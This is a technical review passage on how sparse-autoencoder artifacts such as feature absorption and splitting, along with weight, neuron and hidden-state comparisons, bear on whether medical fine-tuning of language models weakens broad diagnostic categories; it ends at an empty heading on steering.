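Feature splitting occurs when a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it by looking for features that detect a word's first letter, which is easy to check. In one Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found separate features for words starting with lowercase and capital L. They trained a probe on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.

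Feature splitting does limited harm, because the narrower features together still cover the category. Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature still exists and mostly works. But it doesn't fire on some inputs where it should, because a more specific feature encodes its content instead.

Chanin and colleagues found a feature that detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but removing only the part of it outside the probe's direction had no significant effect.

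In a small simulation of four concepts with directions at right angles to one another, the sparsity penalty caused absorption. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one feature for each. But when one concept occurred only alongside another, as "short" occurs only alongside "starts with S", the broad concept's feature stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. The specific concept's feature pointed along the sum of the two concepts' directions. The autoencoder could then rebuild the input just as well with one active feature instead of two, which lowered the sparsity penalty.

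Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher than the measured rate, because a case counted only if the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated.

### Two readings of one hidden state

A medical example needs only two directions. Let **c** stand for circulatory disease and **s** for chest pain on exertion, both of length 1 and at right angles. A patient with both has the hidden state

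**h** = 2**c** + **s**.

Dictionary A has the entries **c** and **s**, so it reads category 2 and symptom 1. Dictionary B has the entries **c** and (2**c** + **s**)/√5, where dividing by √5 gives the second entry a length of 1. It reads category 0 and symptom √5, or about 2.24, because

0 · **c** + √5 · (2**c** + **s**)/√5 = 2**c** + **s**.

Both dictionaries rebuild the hidden state exactly, and its projection on **c** is 2 in both cases. But the activations add up to 3 in A and 2.24 in B, so a penalty on total activation favours B.

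B's category feature can still look healthy. Suppose its encoder computes

category = ReLU((**c** − 2**s**) · **h**)

symptom = ReLU(√5 **s** · **h**).

For a circulatory patient without chest pain, **h** = 2**c**, and B correctly reads 2 and 0. The category feature falls silent only when the chest pain is present. Among 100 circulatory patients, 20 of whom have chest pain, the averages would be:

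| Mean over 100 patients (invented) | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Category feature | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Symptom feature | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Projection on **c** | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Using A before fine-tuning and B afterwards would give the category a change score of −0.40 and the symptom a score of +0.25. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but no hidden state has changed.

Dictionary B works well only if the symptom rarely occurs without the category. If a patient's chest pain comes from acid reflux, **h** = **s**, but B would rebuild it as 2**c** + **s**, wrongly adding circulatory disease. Angina always belongs to the circulatory category, so full absorption is more likely with angina than with chest pain. A looser link can still cause partial absorption. In another of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the specific concept occurred with the broad one 95% of the time and alone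 5% of the time. The broad feature's activation was 1.00 when the broad concept occurred alone but only 0.67 when both concepts were present.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the idea that absorbing features are special cases of the broad one. Of 7,067 absorbing features in 31 autoencoders, 99.99% overlapped with the broad feature without either containing the other, and none lay inside it. Where the two overlapped, the autoencoder used the more specific one. If this is right, chest pain could absorb part of the circulatory category without being a kind of circulatory disease. Each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the broad feature missed, so a category's missing content could be spread across many symptom features.

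Sparsity can also push the other way, so that one broad entry replaces several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this saves more than it costs. Suppose a patient has *k* findings from one category, and each adds one unit along the shared category direction and α units along a direction of its own. If every active entry costs λ, then *k* specific entries cost λ*k* and leave no error. A single category entry costs only λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The category entry is cheaper when

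λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1).

For a patient with three findings and λ = 0.5, the dictionary uses the category entry if α² is 0.30, because λ is above the threshold of 0.45. If α² rises to 0.36, the threshold rises to 0.54 and the dictionary uses the three specific entries instead. α only has to increase by about 10% for this to happen, and the category's share of the hidden state stays the same. A researcher who trained a new dictionary for each model might therefore find one category before fine-tuning and three symptoms after it.

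The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings, and autoencoders trained on simulated data came close to its prediction in 12 of 16. The evidence from real language models is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found the predicted ordering in dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a small model, using families of everyday nouns. They had replaced their preregistered measure after finding that it mostly reflected family size, but they settled on the new one before testing it on unseen families.

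### What a shared dictionary rules out

Using one dictionary for both models prevents the switch from A to B. The encoder is a fixed function, so identical hidden states get identical activations. If the two models' activations differ on the same text, their hidden states must differ too. The difference in hidden states may still be much smaller than the difference in activations, or of a different kind.

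Suppose a shared dictionary has B's two entries but keeps only the one with the larger dot product with **h**. For a hidden state 2**c** + *t***s**, the category entry scores 2 and the symptom entry scores (4 + *t*)/√5. At *t* = 0.45, the symptom entry scores 1.99, so the dictionary keeps the category entry, with a value of 2. At *t* = 0.50, the symptom entry scores 2.01, so the dictionary keeps that one instead and the category entry's value drops to 0. The hidden state moved by 0.05, or 2.4% of its length, and its projection on **c** stayed at 2.

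Few autoencoders keep just one entry, but B's original encoder has a milder version of the same problem. Between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, its category reading is 2 − 2*t* and its symptom reading is √5*t*. If fine-tuning raises *t* from 0.5 to 0.6, the symptom reading rises from 1.12 to 1.34 and the category reading falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The symptom did strengthen, but the apparent weakening of the category is an artifact.

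Real encoders can be unstable too. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and compared the features active on the noun. The adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of these features. In Gemma 3 270M, they examined lost features that had been active in earlier layers. For about 80% of these, the encoder's values on the noun were close to zero rather than strongly negative, which suggests that most had slipped below the threshold for firing.

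These percentages don't transfer directly to fine-tuning, because the experiment changed the text, not the model. An extra word could easily alter a noun's hidden state more than a short round of medical training would. But threshold effects like these might partly explain why Galichin and colleagues found low overlap between the features active before and after chat training.

### Dictionaries trained on medical text

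The text used to train a dictionary also affects its level of detail. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. On medical text, their dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries did at similar levels of sparsity. A linear map also predicted less of their remaining error, which suggests that the medical dictionaries missed fewer concepts.

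To test whether the features were interpretable, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write a description of each one and measured how well the description predicted which passages would activate it. These are some of the examples they give:

| Medical dictionary | F1 | Gemma Scope | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| The femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | Statistical measures such as mean and age | 0.97 |
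| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Atria and ventricles of the heart | 0.93 | Images in medical contexts | 0.91 |

A high F1 doesn't make a feature medically useful, since the feature for "often" scores higher than the one for taste sensations. The features in these examples differ mainly in what they describe. If a researcher used Gemma Scope on the base model and a medical dictionary on the fine-tuned one, features for diseases and anatomy would seem to emerge during fine-tuning, though they came from the new dictionary.

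The better reconstruction is also to be expected, because O'Neill and colleagues tested their dictionaries on the same kind of text they had trained them on. They argue that specialised training reduces absorption, but they did not measure absorption of medical concepts. They note that the usual benchmark relies on first letters, so it is of little use for judging a medical dictionary.

### Nested dictionaries

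A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep broad and specific concepts apart. It contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each made up of the first *m* entries of the full one. Training minimises the sum of their errors,

L = Σₘ ‖**h** − **ĥ**ₘ‖²,

where **ĥ**ₘ is the hidden state rebuilt from the first *m* entries alone. The smallest dictionary has to do a reasonable job by itself, which encourages it to learn broad concepts.

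This increases the penalty for absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains **c** but not the chest-pain entry. For the patient with **h** = 2**c** + **s**, its error would be 5 if the category feature were silent, but 1 if the feature read 2. In a simulation with nested concepts, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a standard autoencoder silenced broad features whenever a specific one was active, whereas the Matryoshka version recovered them.

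Matryoshka autoencoders also had much less splitting and absorption than other designs on Gemma 2 2B, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which used SAEBench, a standard set of tests. However, Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar losses of features in Matryoshka and other autoencoders, and concluded that absorption was unlikely to be the main cause of these losses.

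Medical researchers have begun to use the design. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied it to MAIRA-2, a radiology model, to reduce splitting. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied it to data from patients who had abdominal CT scans. Existing models first converted each scan, radiology report and set of laboratory results into a single vector. Holland and colleagues then trained an autoencoder for each type of data, with nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 entries, of which 40 could be active at once.

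The Matryoshka versions generalised better to patients at another hospital than a standard autoencoder did. A language model tested the features linked to future disease by reading a description of each one and trying to pick out the patients whose data activated it from a mixed group. It reached at least 75% accuracy for 88.6% of the features from reports and 52.5% of those from scans. Some splitting remained, since two laboratory features were labelled "low serum albumin" and a third "severe hypoalbuminemia", which means very low albumin.

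The sparse features also lost some clinical information. For radiology reports, the average AUC for predicting future disease fell from 0.72 with the original vectors to 0.63 with the features, though for scans it stayed at 0.73. Glyph did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, but its results for reports show that a dictionary's features can lose information that is still present in the model.

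### Checking for artifacts

The most direct check is to build a category direction from labelled notes, without using the dictionary, and project both models' hidden states onto it. If the category feature weakens but this projection does not, the dictionary is the likely cause of the apparent shift. The labelled groups should have similar symptoms, so that the direction for circulatory disease doesn't partly encode chest pain. Researchers should also build a new direction from the fine-tuned model, in case the category's direction has rotated.

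A second check is to repeat the analysis with dictionaries of several sizes and sparsity levels. Absorption tends to increase with both, so if a category weakens only in the widest or sparsest dictionaries, absorption may be the cause. Researchers should also vary the random seed, which sets the starting point for training. A 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned substantially different features when only the seed differed. Agreement across dictionaries helps but is not conclusive, because absorption could affect all of them.

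Finally, researchers can test the category and its symptoms together. The total amount of category in a group of features is

Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (**d**ᵢ · **c**),

where *f*ᵢ is each feature's activation and **d**ᵢ its direction. For the patient with chest pain, dictionary A gives 2 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 2. Dictionary B gives 0 · 1 + √5 · (2/√5), which is also 2. The total stays the same even though the category feature went from 2 to 0.

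A common rule for grouping features treats one as the parent of another if it fires whenever the other does. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that this rule is not enough, because it makes features that fire very often the parents of many unrelated ones. The rule also misses absorption, in which the parent is inactive exactly when the child fires. Comparing the directions of features may help identify related ones. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that features active in the same passages in Gemma 2 2B tended to point in similar directions, far more than chance would predict. Medical labels would still be needed to decide which features belong to a category.

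Tests of causal effect should also cover the whole group of features. A better test than removing one feature is to subtract only the part of each feature that lies along **c**, in both models, and compare how far the probability of a circulatory diagnosis falls. Removing an inactive category feature changes nothing, even if the model relies heavily on the category, and removing the entire chest-pain feature would also remove the symptom.

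## Weight and neuron comparisons of released medical models

Directly comparing two models' weights and neurons avoids the artifacts that a feature dictionary can introduce. Two studies did this with released medical models and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. Tanwar and colleagues concluded that medical fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's representation space. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of two other medical models, found a broad change that could not be traced to any one kind of component.

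### Active neurons

Tanwar and colleagues compared eight models from three families. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they used the base model, the developer's instruction-tuned version and an Aloe medical model. For Phi-3.5, they used the instruction-tuned model and MediPhi, a medical model built from it. They ran each model on 100 million tokens from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles.

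For each layer's feed-forward network (MLP), the researchers wrote a string with a 1 for every active neuron (one with a value above zero) and a 0 for every other neuron. They then measured the edit distance between the base and fine-tuned models' strings, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and divided it by the number of neurons.

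The distance stayed small at every layer in all three families, though it rose sharply in the last layers of Llama and peaked early in Phi. The share of active neurons was also similar within each family. Tanwar and colleagues had expected the medical models to activate more neurons, but concluded that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing neurons.

Edit distance can make two models look more alike than they are because it can match neurons at different positions, even though neuron 5 in the base model corresponds to neuron 5 in the fine-tuned model. For example, the strings 01010101 and 10101010 differ at all eight positions, but deleting the first 0 and adding a 0 at the end turns one into the other, so their normalised distance is only 0.25. Edit distance also ignores the strength of activations, so it would be zero if fine-tuning made every activation a quarter weaker.

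To check whether the active neurons matter for medicine, the researchers switched off those with the highest average activation in the Llama and Qwen models. Scores on medical benchmarks fell by an average of 20% without the top 1% of neurons, 62.6% without the top 5%, and 93% without any of the active neurons. These benchmarks were all medical, so the losses could simply reflect damage to the models' general language ability.

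A small experiment in *Beyond Endpoint Gains* supports that explanation. The paper estimated which MLP neurons in MedGemma contributed most on 64 medical questions and on 64 questions from non-medical tests where MedGemma did worse than Gemma. About 88 of the top 100 neurons were the same for both sets. Only about 35 of the top 100 for medical questions were also among the 100 whose activations differed most between Gemma and MedGemma.

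### Tuning vectors

Tanwar and colleagues call the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights a tuning vector:

*T* = θ_tuned − θ_base.

They subtracted this vector from each medical model and tested the result on ten medical benchmarks. They also tested the base models separately.

| Average accuracy (%) | Medical model | After subtracting the tuning vector | Base model, tested separately |
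|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Aloe Alpha | 72.4 | 25.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Aloe Beta | 80.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Phi-3.5, MediPhi | 79.3 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The relative losses were 65% for Llama, 7% for Qwen and less than 1% for Phi. On tasks that required written text, such as clinical notes, scores fell by 25% for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

Subtracting a tuning vector from the tuned model restores the base model, because θ_tuned − (θ_tuned − θ_base) = θ_base. The last two columns therefore describe the same model, yet for Llama they differ by 44 points, so the loss for Llama does not establish that a small change in the weights accounts for most of the model's medical ability.

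Most of the 65% loss seems to come from a prompt format that was unfamiliar to the base model. The researchers prompted the restored base model in the same way as the medical model, and only 55% of its answers had a valid format, compared with 95% when they tested the base model separately.

Comparing the first and last columns suggests that fine-tuning improved accuracy by about 3 points for Llama, 5 for Qwen and half a point for Phi. Even these gains are uncertain, because scores on the medical genetics benchmark move in steps of 9.09 points. This implies it had only 11 questions, so one answer could change the overall average by 0.9 points.

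The gains for Llama and Qwen also reflect the general chat training that the Aloe models received alongside their medical training. Of the three comparisons, the one with MediPhi best isolates the effect of medical training because MediPhi started from a model that could already follow instructions, and it showed the smallest improvement.

### New directions and matrix shapes

Tanwar and colleagues next asked whether a tuning vector strengthens directions that the base model already uses or adds new ones. For each weight matrix, they found the *k* strongest output directions, with *k* large enough to cover 99.75% of the matrix's squared size. They then measured how much of the update lies within those directions. The published scores correspond to

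alignment = ‖*U*ₖ*U*ₖᵀ*T*‖² / ‖*T*‖²,

where the columns of *U*ₖ are the *k* directions. A score near 1 means that the update mostly adjusts existing directions, and a low score means that it mostly adds new ones.

| Matrix | Llama 3, Aloe Alpha | Qwen2.5, Aloe Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 0.751 | 0.805 |
| Attention: key | 0.914 | 0.936 |
| Attention: value | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| Attention: output | 0.800 | 0.818 |
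| MLP: gate | 0.278 | 0.195 |
| MLP: up | 0.281 | 0.211 |
| MLP: down | 0.975 | 0.987 |

The gate and up matrices determine how strongly each MLP neuron fires, and the down matrix writes the result back to the hidden state. The researchers concluded from these scores that fine-tuning mostly amplifies existing directions in the attention heads and adds new ones to the MLP layers through the gate and up matrices.

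But a random update would score about the same on the gate and up matrices. In Llama 3 8B, these matrices have 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so their outputs can cover at most 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions. On average, at most 4,096/14,336 = 0.286 of a random update would fall within those dimensions, and the measured scores were 0.278 and 0.281. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average for a random update is at most 3,584/18,944 = 0.189, and the measured scores were 0.195 and 0.211. The down matrix has the opposite shape, so its strongest directions cover nearly all of its output space, and even a random update would score close to 1.

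The contrast between the MLP matrices may therefore come from their shapes and have little to do with medicine. The same scores for Qwen's coding and mathematics models ranged from 0.33 to 0.46, well above the random level, so their updates partly followed existing directions.

### From the general model to the medical one

The audit in *Beyond Endpoint Gains* asked how much of a medical model's improvement comes from the change in its weights, and from which part of that change. It compared Gemma-3-4B-IT with MedGemma-4B-IT, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. For each pair, it built a series of intermediate models:

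*W*(*t*) = *W*_base + *t* Δ*W*, where Δ*W* = *W*_medical − *W*_base.

At *t* = 0 the model has the general weights, and at *t* = 0.5 it is halfway to the medical ones. The audit changed only the attention and MLP matrices in each model's language decoder, 238 for Gemma and 196 for Qwen. The embeddings, normalisation weights and output layer kept their general values throughout.

All the models answered 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions. MedGemma got 58.2% right, compared with 49.8% for Gemma. HuatuoGPT-o1 got 69.3%, compared with 64.8% for Qwen. The audit then calculated how much of this gain each intermediate model had:

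retention = (accuracy of *W*(*t*) − general model's accuracy) / (medical model's accuracy − general model's accuracy).

At *t* = 1, retention was 0.974 for the Gemma pair and 1.183 for the Qwen pair. MedGemma answered about 153 more questions correctly than Gemma, and its reconstruction answered 149 more than Gemma. HuatuoGPT-o1 answered 82 more than Qwen, and its reconstruction answered 97 more than Qwen. The 95% confidence interval for the Qwen pair's retention, 0.962 to 1.547, includes 1, so the reconstruction's extra 15 correct answers could be due to chance.

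At *t* = 1, almost all the weights are those of the medical model, so these results mainly show that the parts left unchanged contributed little to the gain. At *t* = 0.5, both pairs already had about 87% of the gain, so the second half of the update added little medical accuracy.

The updates also changed performance outside medicine. On 7,325 non-clinical questions, MedGemma's overall accuracy was 0.9 points higher than Gemma's, a difference that could be due to chance. But its score fell from 70.4% to 67.2% on a test of common sense and rose from 46.5% to 55.7% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

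Some of these changes may not come from medical training. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google continued training from the pretrained Gemma 3, before instruction tuning, and then gave MedGemma its own post-training with medical material added. MedGemma and Gemma-3-4B-IT therefore share a pretrained base but were post-trained separately, so the differences between them also include differences in general post-training.

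### Looking for the component responsible

The audit then applied only part of each update. It tested the MLP matrices alone, and compared them with random selections of attention and MLP matrices that had either the same number of parameters or the same total squared change. It also ran rollbacks, which start from the complete update and return one family of matrices, *S*, towards its general values:

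*W*_rollback = *W*(1) − (1 − α) Δ*W*_S.

At α = 0, the rollback removes that family's update completely. The random rows in the table are averages over ten selections.

| Medical retention | Gemma to MedGemma | Qwen to HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full update | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| MLP matrices only | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random matrices, same number of parameters | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random matrices, same squared change | 0.563 | 1.098 |
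| Attention rolled back | 0.699 | 0.756 |
| MLP rolled back | 0.359 | 0.293 |

The MLP matrices alone reproduced most of the gain, but they contain 83% of the parameters in the Gemma comparison and 87% in the Qwen comparison. Random selections of the same number of parameters did better on average in both. When the random selections instead matched the MLP matrices in squared change, the MLP matrices did better than the random average for Gemma, but worse than all ten random selections for Qwen. The audit concluded that the apparent importance of the MLP layers depends largely on how much of the update they contain.

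These controls are not very sensitive, though. Attention has only 17% of Gemma's parameters, so a random selection of 83% of the parameters has to take at least four-fifths of them from the MLP layers. With that much overlap, a real advantage for the MLP matrices would be hard to detect.

The rollbacks did not isolate a medical component either. Removing the MLP update erased more of the medical gain than removing the attention update did, but it also reversed more of the losses on non-clinical tests that had worsened. In the Qwen pair, removing the MLP update kept 29% of the medical gain and reversed 99% of those losses, while removing the attention update kept 76% of the gain and reversed 39% of the losses.

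An inconsistency makes the Qwen figures harder to interpret. Completely rolling back attention leaves only the MLP update, so the second and fifth rows of the table should be equal. They are equal for Gemma, but for Qwen they differ by 0.268, or about 22 questions.

In the Gemma pair, the medical gain roughly follows the amount of change, as we would expect if the gain were spread fairly evenly over the update. The MLP matrices account for 65% of the squared change and retain 0.699 of the gain on their own, while attention accounts for 35% and retains 0.359. In the Qwen pair, attention accounts for only 12% of the squared change but retains about 0.3 of the gain, so the amount of change can't fully explain the gain.

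A finer test on the Qwen pair also suggests that the gain is spread out. Of the seven matrix types, the MLP down matrices gave the highest retention on their own, at 0.512. Leaving out any single type still gave a retention of at least 1.085, so the other types can apparently compensate for the missing one.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared individual attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical, a medical model from the same family. They calculated how strongly each component pushed the model towards each possible answer. When the models had to choose the correct definition of a medical term, the same four components were the most accurate in both. The rankings of all components were also similar, with a weighted correlation of 0.72.

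UltraMedical did slightly worse than the other model on definitions (74.1% correct against 76.1%) and clearly worse at judging whether a word in a clinical note was jargon (53.1% against 58.8%). On questions that only one model got right, nearly all of UltraMedical's errors came from labelling ordinary words, such as "tablet", as jargon. Reducing the weight of some components, including one attention head that made the jargon label more likely, raised its accuracy to 56.1%.

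Keng and Sun concluded that fine-tuning had mostly changed how much the model relied on existing components. Their method measures only each component's direct effect on the answer, so fine-tuning could still have changed how components influence one another.

### How a small change can have a high rank

Tanwar and colleagues based their claim about a small subspace partly on the cosine similarity between the weights before and after fine-tuning, which was 0.9975 for the Llama medical model and 0.9998 for both the Qwen and Phi medical models. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* instead estimated the effective rank of an update, meaning how many directions it uses. For MedGemma's MLP matrices, the average was about 2,170 out of a possible 2,560.

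These findings are compatible, because cosine similarity depends mainly on the size of an update and rank depends on how it is spread. Suppose the base matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Fine-tuning adds 0.02 immediately to the right of each diagonal entry, and for the last row, which has no room on the right, in the first column. The update then has 1,000 equally strong directions, the highest rank possible. But the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is

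1/√(1 + 0.02²) = 0.9998,

the same as for MediPhi. A high cosine shows that an update is small compared with the weights, but not that it is confined to a few directions.

The two studies also examined updates of very different sizes. If an update is at right angles to the base weights, a cosine of 0.9975 means the update is about 7% as large as the weights, and 0.9998 means about 2%. MedGemma's decoder weights changed by an average of 24% to 37%, depending on the type of matrix, which would give a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97.

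An update of a few percent can still matter a great deal. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, changing each matrix by the same amount as the model's real post-training, which had produced a working assistant. The noise reduced the base model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%.

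A high rank should also be compared with the rank of random noise. Altaf examined 13 pairs of released general, coding and mathematics models. When he counted directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest, the updates used 91% to 99% of the available directions, almost as many as a random matrix. He also calculated their stable rank, the total squared size of an update divided by the squared size of its strongest direction. By this measure, the updates were 1.6 to 27 times more concentrated than noise. They had a few strong directions and many weaker ones, so researchers could reasonably describe the same update as concentrated or as high-rank.

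MedGemma's MLP updates seem only mildly concentrated. Their 32 strongest directions contained 3% to 4% of the squared change. An even spread would give 1.25%, and random noise would give somewhat more.

The studies disagree about whether medical fine-tuning is confined to a small subspace. The evidence for confinement is weaker, because a high cosine similarity can't show confinement, edit distance understates differences, and the alignment scores for the gate and up matrices resemble those of a random update. The evidence for a broad change comes from direct measurements of the spread, but in other models, including one whose update contains much more than medical training. Calculating the ranks of the Aloe and MediPhi updates and comparing them with noise would directly settle the question for those models.

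However, knowing the rank of a model's weight updates would reveal little about what the model had learned. Altaf also fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and computer code, and the instruction updates did not stand out from the others. Training on text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated updates.

### Why these comparisons can't test the hypothesis

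Neither of the two main studies links its results to a specific medical concept. The neuron strings have no labels for circulatory disease or chest pain, and the benchmark scores combine questions about many diseases and symptoms. The studies therefore can't show whether fine-tuning causes a shift from broad categories to specific symptoms.

The changes that Tanwar and colleagues measured could also easily include such a shift. Suppose a weight matrix has 4,096 equally strong output directions, one of which represents circulatory disease. Weakening that direction by a quarter leaves a cosine similarity above 0.99999 between the old and new matrices. Weakening 100 category directions by a quarter gives 0.9992, and strengthening 100 symptom directions by a quarter gives 0.9993. All three values are higher than the 0.9975 they measured for the Llama medical model, and the last two are almost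 the same even though one comes from weakening concepts and the other from strengthening them.

Linear CKA has the same limitation. Researchers have to look for specific diagnostic categories in MedGemma's hidden states to find out whether its broad categories weakened.

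## Diagnostic categories read from hidden states

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found ICD disease chapters, which are broad diagnostic categories, in the hidden states of all eleven Qwen and Gemma models they examined, including three medical models. This is evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that medical fine-tuning erases broad categories, but fine-tuning could still have weakened some of them.

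The study was designed to test whether language models represent these categories and use them, not to compare models before and after fine-tuning. It includes a related general model for each medical model, which allows some comparisons, but in two of the three pairs the models also differ in ways other than training on medical text. Chapters are also too broad for the results to show whether any symptom feature strengthened.

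### Building a chapter direction

The researchers used 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records, with no more than 1,000 notes from any chapter. They built the directions and chose the settings on half the notes, then calculated the results on the other half. For models with 27 billion parameters or more, they used a set of 4,334 notes.

They averaged each note's hidden states over all its tokens and ran the average through a sparse autoencoder to get the activations **f**. The direction for a chapter is

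**v** = *D* (mean **f** inside the chapter − mean **f** outside it),

where *D* is the autoencoder's decoder matrix. The constant **c** in the rebuilt hidden state **ĥ** cancels in the subtraction, so this is the same as

**v** = mean **ĥ** inside the chapter − mean **ĥ** outside it.

A chapter direction is therefore a difference of averages, computed from rebuilt hidden states instead of the originals. It is fairly robust to feature absorption because the rebuilt hidden state keeps any part of a category that a symptom feature has absorbed.

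Averaging before encoding still favours broad categories, because ten tokens about chest pain make up only 0.5% of the average in a 2,000-token note.

### Reading the chapters from clinical notes

For each chapter, the researchers also searched the dictionary for the single feature that best separated its notes from the rest. At the best layer, these features had an average AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. A logistic probe, which can use the whole hidden state, reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. In the best cases, one feature did almost as well as the probe. The AUC was nearly as high in the early layers as in the late ones.

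Discharge summaries make this task much easier than triage. They normally include a section that names the diagnosis, and the researchers did not remove it. A hidden state could reflect circulatory disease simply because the note mentions a myocardial infarction.

To find out what the features respond to, the researchers took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other kinds of text:

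| Text | Five Qwen-family models | Qwen3-8B-Base | II-Medical-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The diagnosis alone, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0–2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| The chapter's title | 1.3–2.9 | not reported | 1.3 |
| Full notes from a neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sentences about geography, sport and food | 0–0.016 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

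The notes from neighbouring chapters are the best control, because they are also long and clinical. Almost none of the features responded to them, so the features detect something more specific than medical writing. The low counts for diagnoses and titles are harder to interpret, since a text of three or four words gives a feature few chances to fire.

II-Medical-8B had the lowest count for chapter titles. This could suggest a weaker link to the abstract name of a category, but there is no figure for Qwen3-8B-Base to compare it with. The test also can't show whether a feature fires on fewer notes after fine-tuning, because the count for full notes is ten by construction.

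The directions partly depend on the kind of text used to build them. When the researchers applied them to text from patient questions, the directions kept between 45% and 86% of their above-chance separation in the Qwen-family models. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found a similar dependence in four general models, using probes trained to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. Testing the probes on new medical specialties lowered their AUC by only about 0.03, but switching to questions from two other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. Differences in question format did not explain the loss.

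A diagnostic category that remains stable in discharge summaries might still weaken in patient messages or exam questions. Fine-tuning seems most likely to change categories in those kinds of text because medical models often train on them.

### II-Medical-8B and its general relative

Qwen3-8B-Base and II-Medical-8B are the closest match to a before-and-after pair in the Qwen family. The best single features had an average AUC of 0.881 in both models. If medical training had made the chapters hard to detect, the average should have been lower in II-Medical-8B.

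Smaller changes could easily have gone unnoticed. In an average over 17 chapters, a gain in one chapter can offset a loss in another. The researchers also chose the best feature separately for each model, so a different feature could have replaced one that weakened. A uniform drop in activation strength would not change AUC.

Another result from the same study does fit the hypothesis. For the test on patient questions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave each model a reference AUC, the "in-corpus ceiling", which was 0.792 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.691 for II-Medical-8B. Measured from chance (0.5), the medical model's ceiling was about 35% lower. On the patient questions, however, II-Medical-8B did slightly better than Qwen3-8B-Base, at 0.646 against 0.630. The researchers don't explain why the ceilings differ, or why both are far below 0.881.

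Intelligent Internet built II-Medical-8B from Qwen3-8B, which had already gone through general post-training, rather than directly from Qwen3-8B-Base. Any difference between II-Medical-8B and the base model could therefore come from that earlier stage. Testing Qwen3-8B in the same way would show how much of the lower ceiling was present before the medical training.

The study shows that the chapter directions in II-Medical-8B don't depend much on which dictionary is used. The researchers had borrowed the dictionary trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, so they trained a new one on II-Medical-8B's own hidden states at layer 24. The new dictionary explained 97.4% of the variance. The chapter directions from the two dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.835, with all 17 between 0.784 and 0.865. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

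This agreement supports the method but provides little evidence about fine-tuning, because the comparison appears to apply both dictionaries to the same medical model. A chapter direction is a difference between rebuilt averages, so any two accurate dictionaries should give similar directions, however they divide the content into features. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it would not show whether a direction had lost a quarter of its strength.

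### Steering with the chapter directions

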